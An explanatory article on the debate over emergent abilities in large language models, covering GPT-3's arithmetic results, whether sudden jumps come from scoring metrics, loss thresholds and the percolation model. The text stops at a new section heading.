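# Why large models acquire arithmetic and abstract reasoning: the conceptual-threshold hypothesis and its rivals

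## What large models were found to do, and what would explain it

The conceptual-threshold hypothesis is a proposed explanation of how large language models become able to add numbers, follow abstract rules and perform other tasks that nobody programmed into them. According to the hypothesis, a model gains an ability once it has learned a critical amount of the concepts, and the relations among them, that the task depends on. Rival explanations are based on how researchers score the tests, skills that work only in combination, attention patterns that form suddenly during training, or prompts that fail to bring out what a model can already do. The debate grew out of results published between 2020 and 2022, in which models trained mainly to predict text could do arithmetic and some of their abilities seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew.

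A capability here is something a model can do reliably on new inputs of a given kind, such as adding three-digit numbers, so a single correct sum doesn't count.

### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces, whole words or parts of words, into which software cuts the text before the model processes it. In GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020, a token averages about 0.7 of a word. During training the developers' software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. The average error over a text of N tokens is the loss:

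L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

The loss on the text used for this general training is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Nothing in the formula concerns arithmetic. If a web page contains "48 plus 76 is 124", the loss falls a little when the model gives "124" a higher probability at that point, just as it falls when the model gives a higher probability to the correct ending of a French verb.

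GPT-3 is a transformer, a network built as a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a block that processes each position separately. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and the smallest has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can perform before it produces a token.

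Scale means the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. Loss fell along a power law as computation grew, so multiplying the computation by a fixed factor reduced the loss by a roughly fixed proportion, with only small deviations over the whole range. The results on individual tasks were puzzling largely because the loss fell so regularly.

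### Arithmetic in GPT-3

The same researchers tested their models on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 random problems of each kind, and accepted only exact answers. They did not retrain the models for these problems. In the main test, the prompt contained 50 solved examples followed by the new problem. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn from the examples only while processing the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting.

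With 50 examples the largest model solved all the two-digit additions, about 80% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions. It managed 25–26% of four-digit problems and 9–10% of five-digit ones. On two-digit multiplication it reached 29.2%, and on short compound problems such as 6+(4*8) it reached 21.3%. Smaller models did far worse, as these percentages of correct additions show:

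| Parameters | Two-digit, no example | Two-digit, one example | Two-digit, 50 examples | Three-digit, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 2.5 | 19.6 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 15.4 | 73.0 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 80.4 |

The jump is large, but the model size at which it occurs is less certain than it looks. The 13-billion-parameter model solves 15% of two-digit additions with no worked example in the prompt and 73% with one, but it does worse with 50 examples than with one. The series also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a gap of more than thirteenfold, whereas neighbouring models mostly differ in size by a factor of two or three. Nearly all of the improvement in three-digit addition falls inside that gap, so the data cannot show whether accuracy rises suddenly or gradually.

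### The curves of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results of this kind from several model families and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Plotted against training computation, performance stays close to random guessing until some critical scale and then rises well above it. They therefore wrote that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the curve from the smaller models.

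They measured computation in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations carried out by the hardware. A selection from their list gives the scale at which performance left chance, or at which a special technique began to help:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
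| Mathematical word problems, with written intermediate steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Eight-digit addition with a "scratchpad", after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models of the period. The first row gives 13 billion parameters because GPT-3 solved 8.4% of three-digit additions at that size, so the table records the point at which a model stopped failing completely, before it became reliable.

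Wei and colleagues thought the scale at which an ability appears could vary between models. They pointed to 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, on which LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed at about chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better. Possible reasons were PaLM's better training data and its splitting of numbers into separate digits. The ability to follow written instructions also appeared later in smaller models. The technique that produced it at first helped only a model with 68 billion parameters, but other groups soon obtained similar behaviour in models with 11 billion and 1.3 billion.

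For six of the emergent BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues measured how much probability the models assigned to the correct answer. Small models were already improving by that measure while their scores stayed near chance. Some critics take this as a sign that the scoring method creates the jump in performance. Wei and colleagues thought scoring was an incomplete explanation because jumps also occur in classification tasks, and they concluded that there were still few compelling explanations.

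The models have long been superseded, but the definition is still used. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as the most used in the current literature, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it in a textbook-style account, along with the objection about scoring.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

Writers use the word for at least three different observations, and much confusion comes from moving between them.

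In the oldest of these uses, a capability is emergent if nobody trained the model for it. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called it surprising that GPT-3 could perform tasks "it was not explicitly trained on", an ability mostly absent in its 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor, GPT-2. In the second use, which Wei and colleagues made standard, a capability is emergent if it appears suddenly with scale when finished models of different sizes are compared. In a third, a capability is emergent if a single model lacks it at one step of training and has it soon afterwards.

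GPT-3 models could solve word puzzles they were not trained to solve, and this ability improved gradually with model size rather than jumping at a threshold. Brown and colleagues asked the models to restore words whose letters they had rotated, so that "lyinevitab" should give "inevitably". Such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, though the researchers could not rule it out. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy with 100 examples was 4.6, 9.3, 10.7, 14.5, 16.7, 21.9, 27.7 and 37.9%. The classification is still uncertain, because Wei and colleagues list a different unscrambling test, from BIG-Bench, among their sudden cases.

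The models in the last row of the table above, by contrast, were explicitly trained on the task. Nye and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples of one task) to write out the intermediate steps of an eight-digit addition on a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. The scratchpad still helped only in models of about 40 million parameters or more.

A model can improve suddenly within a single training run, while its size stays fixed. Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks often show a long plateau in the loss and then a rapid fall, a pattern that *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses as abrupt learning. The loss in these cases measures the same task the model is trained on. In training on ordinary text, a sharp improvement in in-context learning coincides with the formation of induction heads. These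 are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Sudden change does not require a large model either, since *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuities in miniature ones.

Abrupt learning, a sudden drop in the loss on the training data, is easily confused with grokking. In grokking, that loss has already settled at a low value because the network has memorised its training cases. Accuracy on unseen cases then rises suddenly, sometimes much later.

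When used without qualification, "emergent" describes a capability that is absent in smaller or less trained models and present in larger or more trained ones. This definition covers the second and third uses. It applies however steep the change is, and whether or not anyone trained for the capability.

### A stricter demand from complexity science

Physicists and biologists had been using the word "emergence" long before, and some of them object to all three uses. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) hold that a system shows emergence when it can be described and predicted with a smaller set of coarser variables, which make the fine detail unnecessary. A jump on a benchmark or an observer's surprise is not enough. Their example is fluid dynamics, which predicts what a fluid will do from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, without tracking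 the position and momentum of every particle.

For a language model, this means finding variables of that kind inside the network. A model would qualify if it added numbers using an internal quantity that stands for "the sum so far" or "there is a carry", and if that quantity were enough to predict the answer without reference to millions of individual weights. A model that used a vast number of separate tricks for separate cases would not qualify, even if it had the same score.

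This standard is easier to meet than that of Wei and colleagues in that it does not require suddenness, but it is harder in another respect. The closest to an accepted case is OthelloGPT, which involves no scaling. Researchers trained this transformer only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal values encode the state of the board. But Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to accept it. Another group described the internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", and they judged the evidence to be weak that the network uses its board representation to choose legal moves.

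They also distrust the comparison with physical phase transitions such as the freezing of water. Temperature is a single number, whereas "scale" on the horizontal axis of an emergence plot stands for a large body of text, billions of interacting parameters, or both. A trained system also differs from a crystal because nobody was aiming for the crystal's properties. If training has in effect programmed a capability into the network piece by piece, they see little reason to call the result emergent. They add that a program that runs only once its last part is in place will show a sudden jump in performance, and that suddenness alone does not make the jump emergence.

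One can accept the methodological point without adopting their vocabulary, which most of the machine-learning literature does not use. Accuracy curves record outward behaviour, and quite different internal organisations could produce the same curve, so plotting more curves will not show which one a model has.

### What "without explicit training" amounts to

Nobody set arithmetic as a separate training task for GPT-3, but the model did encounter arithmetic in training. Its training text consisted largely of filtered web pages, together with books and Wikipedia, and text of that sort contains prices, timetables, homework answers and worked sums.

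The model may simply have stored the answers. To check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit test problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating badly rather than recalling the wrong answer. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the search makes wholesale memorisation of their sums implausible, but it would have missed sums set out in columns or phrased in other words.

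Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a subtler dependence on the data. If a model has learned to multiply, they reasoned, it should do about equally well with 23 and with 24, however often each number occurs in its training text. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's data, so they turned to GPT-J-6B, an open model of 6 billion parameters, and to two smaller relatives. All three had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text. The researchers counted how often each number occurs there. Then they posed additions and multiplications in which the first number was below 100 and the second between 1 and 50, and computed a performance gap:

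Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9% of the multiplications correctly. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems that began with one of the most common numbers than on those that began with one of the rarest, so it must have failed more than three quarters of the latter. Multiplication accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between the numbers 23 and 24. For addition, average accuracy was 88.2% and the gap between common and rare numbers was 16.8 points. Even the rarest of these numbers appear in the Pile on the order of millions of times.

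The gap also widened when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. By this measure, it was 89.9 points for multiplication with two examples. The exception was converting decades into years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. With 16 examples, accuracy on this task reached 100% and there was no gap, which is roughly what we would expect if the model were applying a rule that works for every number.

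Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and there are obvious confounders. For example, round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. Their problems also use small numbers, where a model could most easily have seen the answer, so their results do not overturn what the search for three-digit sums in GPT-3's data found. They do show that such a search is too coarse a test. A model that has never seen a particular problem may still succeed because it has seen the numbers in it very often. The results for GPT-J-6B would fit a computation that works on familiar numbers and breaks down on less familiar ones, or a mixture of several methods. They do not fit a stored table or a rule that works equally well on all numbers.

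Current models can mostly no longer be said to learn arithmetic without explicit training, because developers now commonly put worked mathematics into the training data on purpose and, later in training, reward models for correct solutions. When such a model adds correctly, the remaining questions are how the network does it and why the ability arrived when it did.

### The two questions a mechanism must answer

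These are separate questions, and an answer to one can leave the other untouched.

One question is which internal steps the finished model uses to turn "48 plus 76" into "124". A satisfactory answer should identify the components, explain what each contributes, and predict the effect of altering them. For instance, replacing the internal value that represents the tens digit should change the tens digit of the model's output and little else. The answer should also explain the failures, including GPT-3's missed carries and GPT-J-6B's lower accuracy with less frequent numbers.

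The other question is why training on text produced those steps, and why it did so at that size or at that moment in the run, when the loss was falling smoothly all along. A good answer would let researchers predict from the data and the smaller models where the next capability will appear. Wei and colleagues conceded that their analysis of probabilities could not do this. They suggested, as a partial explanation, that a task requiring a certain number of successive steps may need a network with at least a proportional number of layers. This would set a minimum size, but it would not explain why a network above the minimum learns the task, or why it learns it late.

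The incomplete program described by Krakauer and colleagues explains in outline how an ability could appear suddenly, since steady construction can end in a sudden result, but it does not identify the program. Conversely, a researcher could trace every step by which a trained network adds two numbers and still not know whether the ability arrived gradually or suddenly, or whether it came from more data, more parameters or a lucky choice of starting weights. The addition circuits that researchers have since found inside models are evidence about how the models compute sums. By themselves, they do not settle the conceptual-threshold hypothesis, which is a claim about timing, because they are compatible with several accounts of when and why the computation forms.

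## Whether the sudden jump comes from the scoring

Theories about why capabilities appear suddenly are of little use if the capabilities appear gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the published examples are gradual, and that the jump came from how researchers scored the answers. They disputed only emergent abilities, which they defined as abilities that appear both sharply and at an unpredictable scale. They accepted that large models can have capabilities that small models lack, provided these grow steadily in between.

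### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has three premises:

1. The reported jumps appear almost entirely under all-or-nothing scores.
2. The probability that a model gets each single token of an answer right improves smoothly as models grow.
3. An all-or-nothing score converts smooth improvement on single tokens into a steep rise for the whole answer.

If all three hold, the jump is a property of the score, and nothing abrupt has to happen in the models.

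For written answers the usual all-or-nothing score is exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right. To show its effect, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token fall as a power law in the number of parameters N, with a constant c and a negative exponent α:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of the correct token is then p(N) = exp(−loss(N)). If a model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability

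exact match(N) ≈ p(N)^L

As a gentler score they used token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens the two scores compare as follows:

| Probability of each correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
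|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

As per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes 1.5 fewer mistakes per answer, while its exact match rises tenfold. The model in the top row gets a fifth of its tokens right and would on average solve fewer than one problem on a test of 2,000. Its score would probably be zero or very close to it, and a reader of the graph would conclude that it cannot do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues list such small test sets as a second source of false jumps, and too few large models on the graph as a third.

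Their formula gives the same curve for five tokens as for one, shifted towards larger models, on the logarithmic axis that researchers use for model size. With α = −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. In this illustration, a longer answer moves the long flat stretch near zero into the range of sizes that researchers test, without making the curve steeper.

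The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the error can be large. Two models might both get 80% of the tokens right in five-token answers. One makes its mistakes at random places and solves 33% of the problems. The other has stored complete answers to 80% of the problems and gets every token wrong in the rest, so it solves 80%. Exact match therefore depends on both token accuracy and how the errors cluster, which depends on how the model produces its answers.

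Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the answer is often a single letter, so there is nothing to multiply. Wei and colleagues had doubted that scoring fully explains the jumps, partly because they also occur in classification tasks. The reply is that the usual multiple-choice score is a step function, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from zero to full marks.

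### The test on GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 family models that OpenAI then offered through its public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement with size looked smooth.

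The formula leads to two further predictions. If small models only seem to fail because the test is too short, a longer test should reveal some correct answers. With more problems, every model scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. Exact-match accuracy should also shrink by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit, and it did.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that GPT-3's smaller models couldn't multiply or add at all. They are weaker evidence that the improvement is smooth. The largest model was 26 times the size of the next largest one tested, an even wider gap than in the original GPT-3 tests, and token accuracy could have changed suddenly between those two sizes.

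The pretraining loss can decline smoothly even if the model's accuracy on sums does not improve smoothly. The loss is an average over all the training text, and sums are a tiny part of that text, so the error on them could fall abruptly with no visible effect on the average. When small transformers learn abruptly, the loss itself falls suddenly, even though no all-or-nothing score is involved. Researchers therefore have to measure whether token accuracy rises smoothly for each task.

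### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench, and making new ones

Of the models in the debate, outsiders could query only OpenAI's, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for the rest. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they computed an emergence score by dividing the difference between the best and worst results by the typical change in result between neighbouring model sizes. A high score means most of the change happened in very few steps. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-Bench's task designers preferred, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. Similarly, 4 of the 39 metrics appeared in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

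The 92% figure would be more informative alongside how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, since metrics used more often will show more jumps, whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a direct comparison. They took tasks on which the LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice score and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

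They also suggested that some jumps could appear by chance, given at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. They put the number of combinations at around a million. Their figures multiply to about 88,000, which is still enough to expect some accidental jumps.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where nobody had reported any. In autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the images whose error lay below a cutoff, some cutoffs made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single characters, but seemed to improve suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole series correctly. A small convolutional network for handwritten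 digits behaved similarly.

The vision experiments show that the choice of score can create a jump even when the underlying error changes smoothly. They can't establish that this happened in any particular language task, and Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim otherwise. Their paper states that language models may well have emergent abilities, and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer was less guarded in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

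### When partial credit ignores the task

A smooth score is only informative if it rises when the model gets closer to doing the task. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, object that token edit distance fails this condition for addition. Their example is 10 + 11, and they write the model's two-digit answer as xy and its distance from 21 as

(|x − 2| + |y − 1|) / 2

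This formula gives (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for the answer 22 and (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for 11, even though 22 misses the correct sum by 1 and 11 misses it by 10. (Their text gives the value as 1 in both cases, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Schaeffer and colleagues used a different measure, which counts wrong tokens and ignores how wrong they are. If each digit is a token, that count is 1 for both answers, so they tie under either measure.

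The tie is a fair objection, although numerical closeness isn't obviously the right measure either. For 48 + 76 = 124, a model that adds the columns but doesn't carry into the tens answers 114, which is off by 10. A model that only estimates the size of the result might answer 123, which is off by 1. The first model's answer is further off, even though it does more of the addition correctly. Which mistakes deserve partial credit depends on how the model calculates, and we can't learn that by choosing a score.

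Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a related weakness in continuous scores on a BIG-Bench task in which models unscramble words. Exact match showed a jump. Token edit distance improved at first and then levelled off, but it barely distinguished easy words from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match, the result most users want. A different continuous score, based on a network that turns strings into vectors, also correlated poorly with exact match.

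### Tipping points in the loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the scoring argument. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the copies on 12 datasets and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of size. The results for all three models fell on the same curves. At a given loss, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one, though it needed more text to reach that loss.

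On eight datasets, including questions about a given article and everyday common sense, performance improved steadily as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then climbed:

- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in English
- C-Eval, a Chinese collection of exam questions
- GSM8K, mathematical word problems that the models solved with written intermediate steps
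- a Chinese translation of GSM8K

Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with up to 6 billion parameters and on at most 500 billion tokens. None of them scored much above chance on these four datasets.

To test whether the scoring was responsible, they rescored the saved copies on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Each still showed a tipping point at about the same loss. The Brier score did decline before that, but Du and colleagues argue that the decline is not progress. Each question has four options, and a model that knows nothing can assign 0.25 to each of them. Its Brier score is then

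(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that always puts its whole probability on option A also has only chance accuracy, but its score averages 1.5. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore means only that the model has stopped being overconfident. They reinterpret the LaMDA result by the same standard. They infer that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four rescored tasks, and most of the smooth curve covered scores no better than chance.

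Du and colleagues then proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. With chance performance set to zero, they write performance as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η, and as 0 otherwise, where f increases as the loss falls. The older definition in terms of size follows from this one. With the amount of training text fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters as

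L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^a

where L∞ is the loss that no amount of growth removes and N₀ and a are constants. The loss therefore falls below η once N exceeds N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/a). Anyone who compares models of different sizes will see a critical size there, although size matters only through the loss.

On GSM8K, a model gets credit only if its final number is exactly right, and one slip in the intermediate steps can spoil that number. Flat scores near zero are what we would expect on such a test if the scoring argument is right, and Du and colleagues did not rescore it. The case against the scoring argument therefore rests only on the two exam collections and on models trained on a single mixture of text. Outside models could not be used as a check, because the largest open Pythia model never beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released intermediate copies of its LLaMA models. The loss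 value of 2.2 also doesn't carry over to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the software cuts it into tokens.

The change is also milder than the word "jump" suggests. Scores stay flat until the loss falls to 2.2, then rise gradually. This is consistent with the claim that progress past the threshold can be steady. But it weakens the claim that a suitable continuous score makes the ability predictable, because someone who had seen only the flat part, under any of the three scores, would have had no warning of the rise.

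### The format of the test

Even if continuous scores do not remove the threshold on MMLU, the multiple-choice format may have helped create it. To do well, a model must both know the material and match its knowledge to one of four lettered options.

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines training on the test task, the practice of using knowledge of how tests work when preparing a model. This need not involve leaked questions. Newer models had appeared to use computation better than older ones, and high accuracy on MMLU had appeared to arrive suddenly. After adjusting for the practice, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same trend and that accuracy started to rise at a much smaller scale. They report that much of the emergent behaviour vanished, including cases that the choice of metric could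 not explain.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) separates knowledge from format more directly by testing the same facts in several formats during a single training run. The model became competent at completing a sentence after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. It did not become competent at multiple-choice questions with a negation until step 868,000, and at judging whether a statement is true until later still. A fact that the model could supply in one format did not reliably appear in the others. It appeared by the expected step in 72.3% of cases for multiple choice and in only 31.9% for sentence completion.

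Neither study shows that the tipping point at a loss of 2.2 is an artefact of format. Du and colleagues compared models trained on the same mixture of text, so differences in training data can't explain why the models all began to score above chance at the same loss. But a mixture with more exam questions might well have moved the threshold to a higher loss. A rise above chance on an exam is best read as the point at which knowledge, format and prompt first work together, and the model may have acquired the knowledge long before then.

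### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat while scores on individual questions change a great deal. Wu and Lo evaluated 56 open models on six multiple-choice tasks with reported jumps, including MMLU and an arithmetic test from BIG-Bench. They grouped each task's questions by difficulty, based on how well the models below the jump had done on them, and plotted each group separately.

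Performance on hard questions worsened with scale and then recovered, forming a U-shaped curve. Performance on easy questions improved, worsened and then kept improving. Below a certain amount of training computation, the two trends roughly cancelled out and the average stayed flat. Once performance on easy questions began to improve again, both groups rose and the average increased sharply. For the arithmetic test, this happened at about 6 × 10²² FLOPs.

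The Pythia models illustrate the pattern well because they were all trained on the same text in the same order. On an easy question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" was 0.37 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.71 for 160 million and 0.32 for one billion. On a hard question about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%, the probability of the correct answer, 7, was 0.17, 0.04 and 0.08 for the same three models.

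Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that misleads somewhat better models. One question asks from where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The smaller models gave the correct ending, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". Another wrong option, "cold to hot ever", was equally probable, so overlooked negation doesn't fully explain even this example.

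They point to double descent to explain the dip on easy questions. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Researchers link this pattern to overfitting, which fits poorly with Du and colleagues' statement that models usually underfit their text during pretraining.

A further doubt is that Wu and Lo ranked the questions by the results of the same small models whose trend they then plotted, which can produce opposing trends partly from noise. In their favour, three tasks without a reported jump did not show opposing trends under the same procedure. The pattern also depends on the score used. With plain accuracy, results on the hardest questions drop to near zero and stay there, and the U-shape largely disappears.

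Their comparison of scores bears on the whole dispute because it uses the same models throughout. Besides accuracy, it uses two continuous measures, both based on the square of how far the probability of the correct option falls short of one. One measure first rescales the probabilities so that those of the listed options add up to one, while the other uses them unchanged.

| Score | MMLU | Arithmetic | Questions in Persian |
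|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | sharp rise | sharp rise | sharp rise |
| Continuous, rescaled | sharp rise | sharp rise | smooth |
| Continuous, unscaled | sharp rise | no sharp rise | no sharp rise |

This evidence supports Schaeffer and colleagues on the Persian questions and Du and colleagues on MMLU. The arithmetic results could support either side, even though both lower rows use continuous scores. On the hardest sums, small models gave almost no probability to any of the listed options, so the unscaled score stayed near its minimum and could not show which option they favoured. The rescaled score could, and it tracked accuracy more closely on all three tasks, so what a score leaves out matters more here than whether it is continuous.

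Wu and Lo also tried to forecast the rise from the results of smaller models. They fitted separate curves to the easy and the hard questions, averaged them and converted the result into accuracy. For MMLU this predicted the upturn, while the standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy missed it. But they knew where the upturn was when they chose the cut-off for the data, and some other types of curve gave poor forecasts. The method has shown that smaller models contain useful information about the rise, but it has not yet predicted a rise before anyone observed it.

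### The curve and the computation behind it

The scoring argument is about how different scores can change the picture of the same model outputs, and on that point it is now largely accepted. A jump in exact match is no longer enough evidence of an abrupt change in the models, so anyone who claims a real threshold has to show it with a finer measure, as Du and colleagues did for exam questions. Many users still need the whole answer to be right, since an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong. For them, a model whose exact match climbs from 3% to 77% has become useful over that range, even if its token accuracy grew steadily.

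The argument is much weaker on how a model arrives at its answers. Even the third premise, that small gains multiply into a large one, holds whenever several things must all go right, whether they are tokens in an answer or skills a task requires.

A smooth curve can also hide an abrupt change inside the network. A model that adds each column of a two-digit sum correctly but never carries would get every units digit right. With random numbers, it would also get the tens digit right 55% of the time, because only 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits require a carry. If somewhat larger models learned to carry all at once, tens-digit accuracy would jump from 55% to 100%, but average digit accuracy would rise by much less. On a graph with only a few models, the change would look like steady progress. Conversely, exact-match accuracy can shoot up at the end even if the model has been memorising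 sums gradually. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the network contains a mechanism for carrying.

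## The conceptual-threshold hypothesis and the percolation model

If a network does gain a mechanism such as carrying quite suddenly, the conceptual-threshold hypothesis offers a reason. The name covers a family of related ideas, and there seems to be no single paper that defines it. Researchers who hold such views write about phase transitions, percolation or the learning of structure. Their accounts have four premises in common:

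1. The capability rests on general structure in the data, such as a rule or a system of categories, and not on separately memorised cases.
2. A model acquires this structure piece by piece.
3. The pieces improve performance very little until a critical amount of them is in place.
4. The observed jump in performance falls at that point.

For column addition, the pieces might be single-digit sums, place value and the carry. The hypothesis could then be wrong in several ways. A model could score well without any of these pieces if it had memorized the answers to whole problems. Training might build the entire mechanism within a few steps, without first accumulating the pieces gradually. Each new piece might bring its own small gain, so that accuracy climbs steadily. Or all the pieces might be in place long before accuracy jumps, in which case something else must have delayed the jump.

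The claim that partial knowledge is nearly useless needs the most support, since people who know half of a subject can usually answer some questions about it. Partial knowledge might be nearly useless because a task needs several skills at once, so their success rates multiply. In the percolation model, the reason is instead that a large model can use related facts about a category to infer facts it has never seen, but only once it has enough of them for chains of inference to reach across the category.

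Lubana and colleagues developed the percolation version of the hypothesis in a paper for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference. It is the most exact version because it predicts how far the threshold should move when the training data change.

### A definition that needs an order parameter

Lubana and colleagues use "emergent" in a narrower sense than most of the literature. In their definition, a capability emerges with more data, computation or parameters if three conditions hold:

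- Performance on a task that requires the capability improves discontinuously.
- Several tasks show such an improvement at the same time.
- The model learns regularities that underlie the data, and the sudden progress correlates directly with learning them.

They deliberately leave "regularity" informal. It can be anything that makes other tasks easier once a model has learned it, such as the syntax of a language. A jump on one benchmark would not qualify. Du and colleagues' result comes closer, because their models all rose above chance at the same loss on several datasets of exam questions and word problems. Someone would still have to identify what the models learned at that point.

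To detect a regularity, Lubana and colleagues borrow from physics the idea of an order parameter, a quantity that measures how much of a particular kind of order a system has. For example, physicists can tell a crystal from a liquid by measuring how regularly the particles line up with their neighbours, and a liquid from a gas by measuring density. Each of these quantities changes rapidly at some temperature, even if the temperature changes slowly.

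The equivalent for a neural network is a test of the regularity itself, separate from the tasks that depend on it. Researchers need such a test to check whether the structure appeared before the jump in performance. Otherwise, saying "the model crossed a conceptual threshold" only redescribes the jump. The order parameters in this experiment still test the model's output, however, and a model may have a concept before its output shows it.

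### A language with known rules

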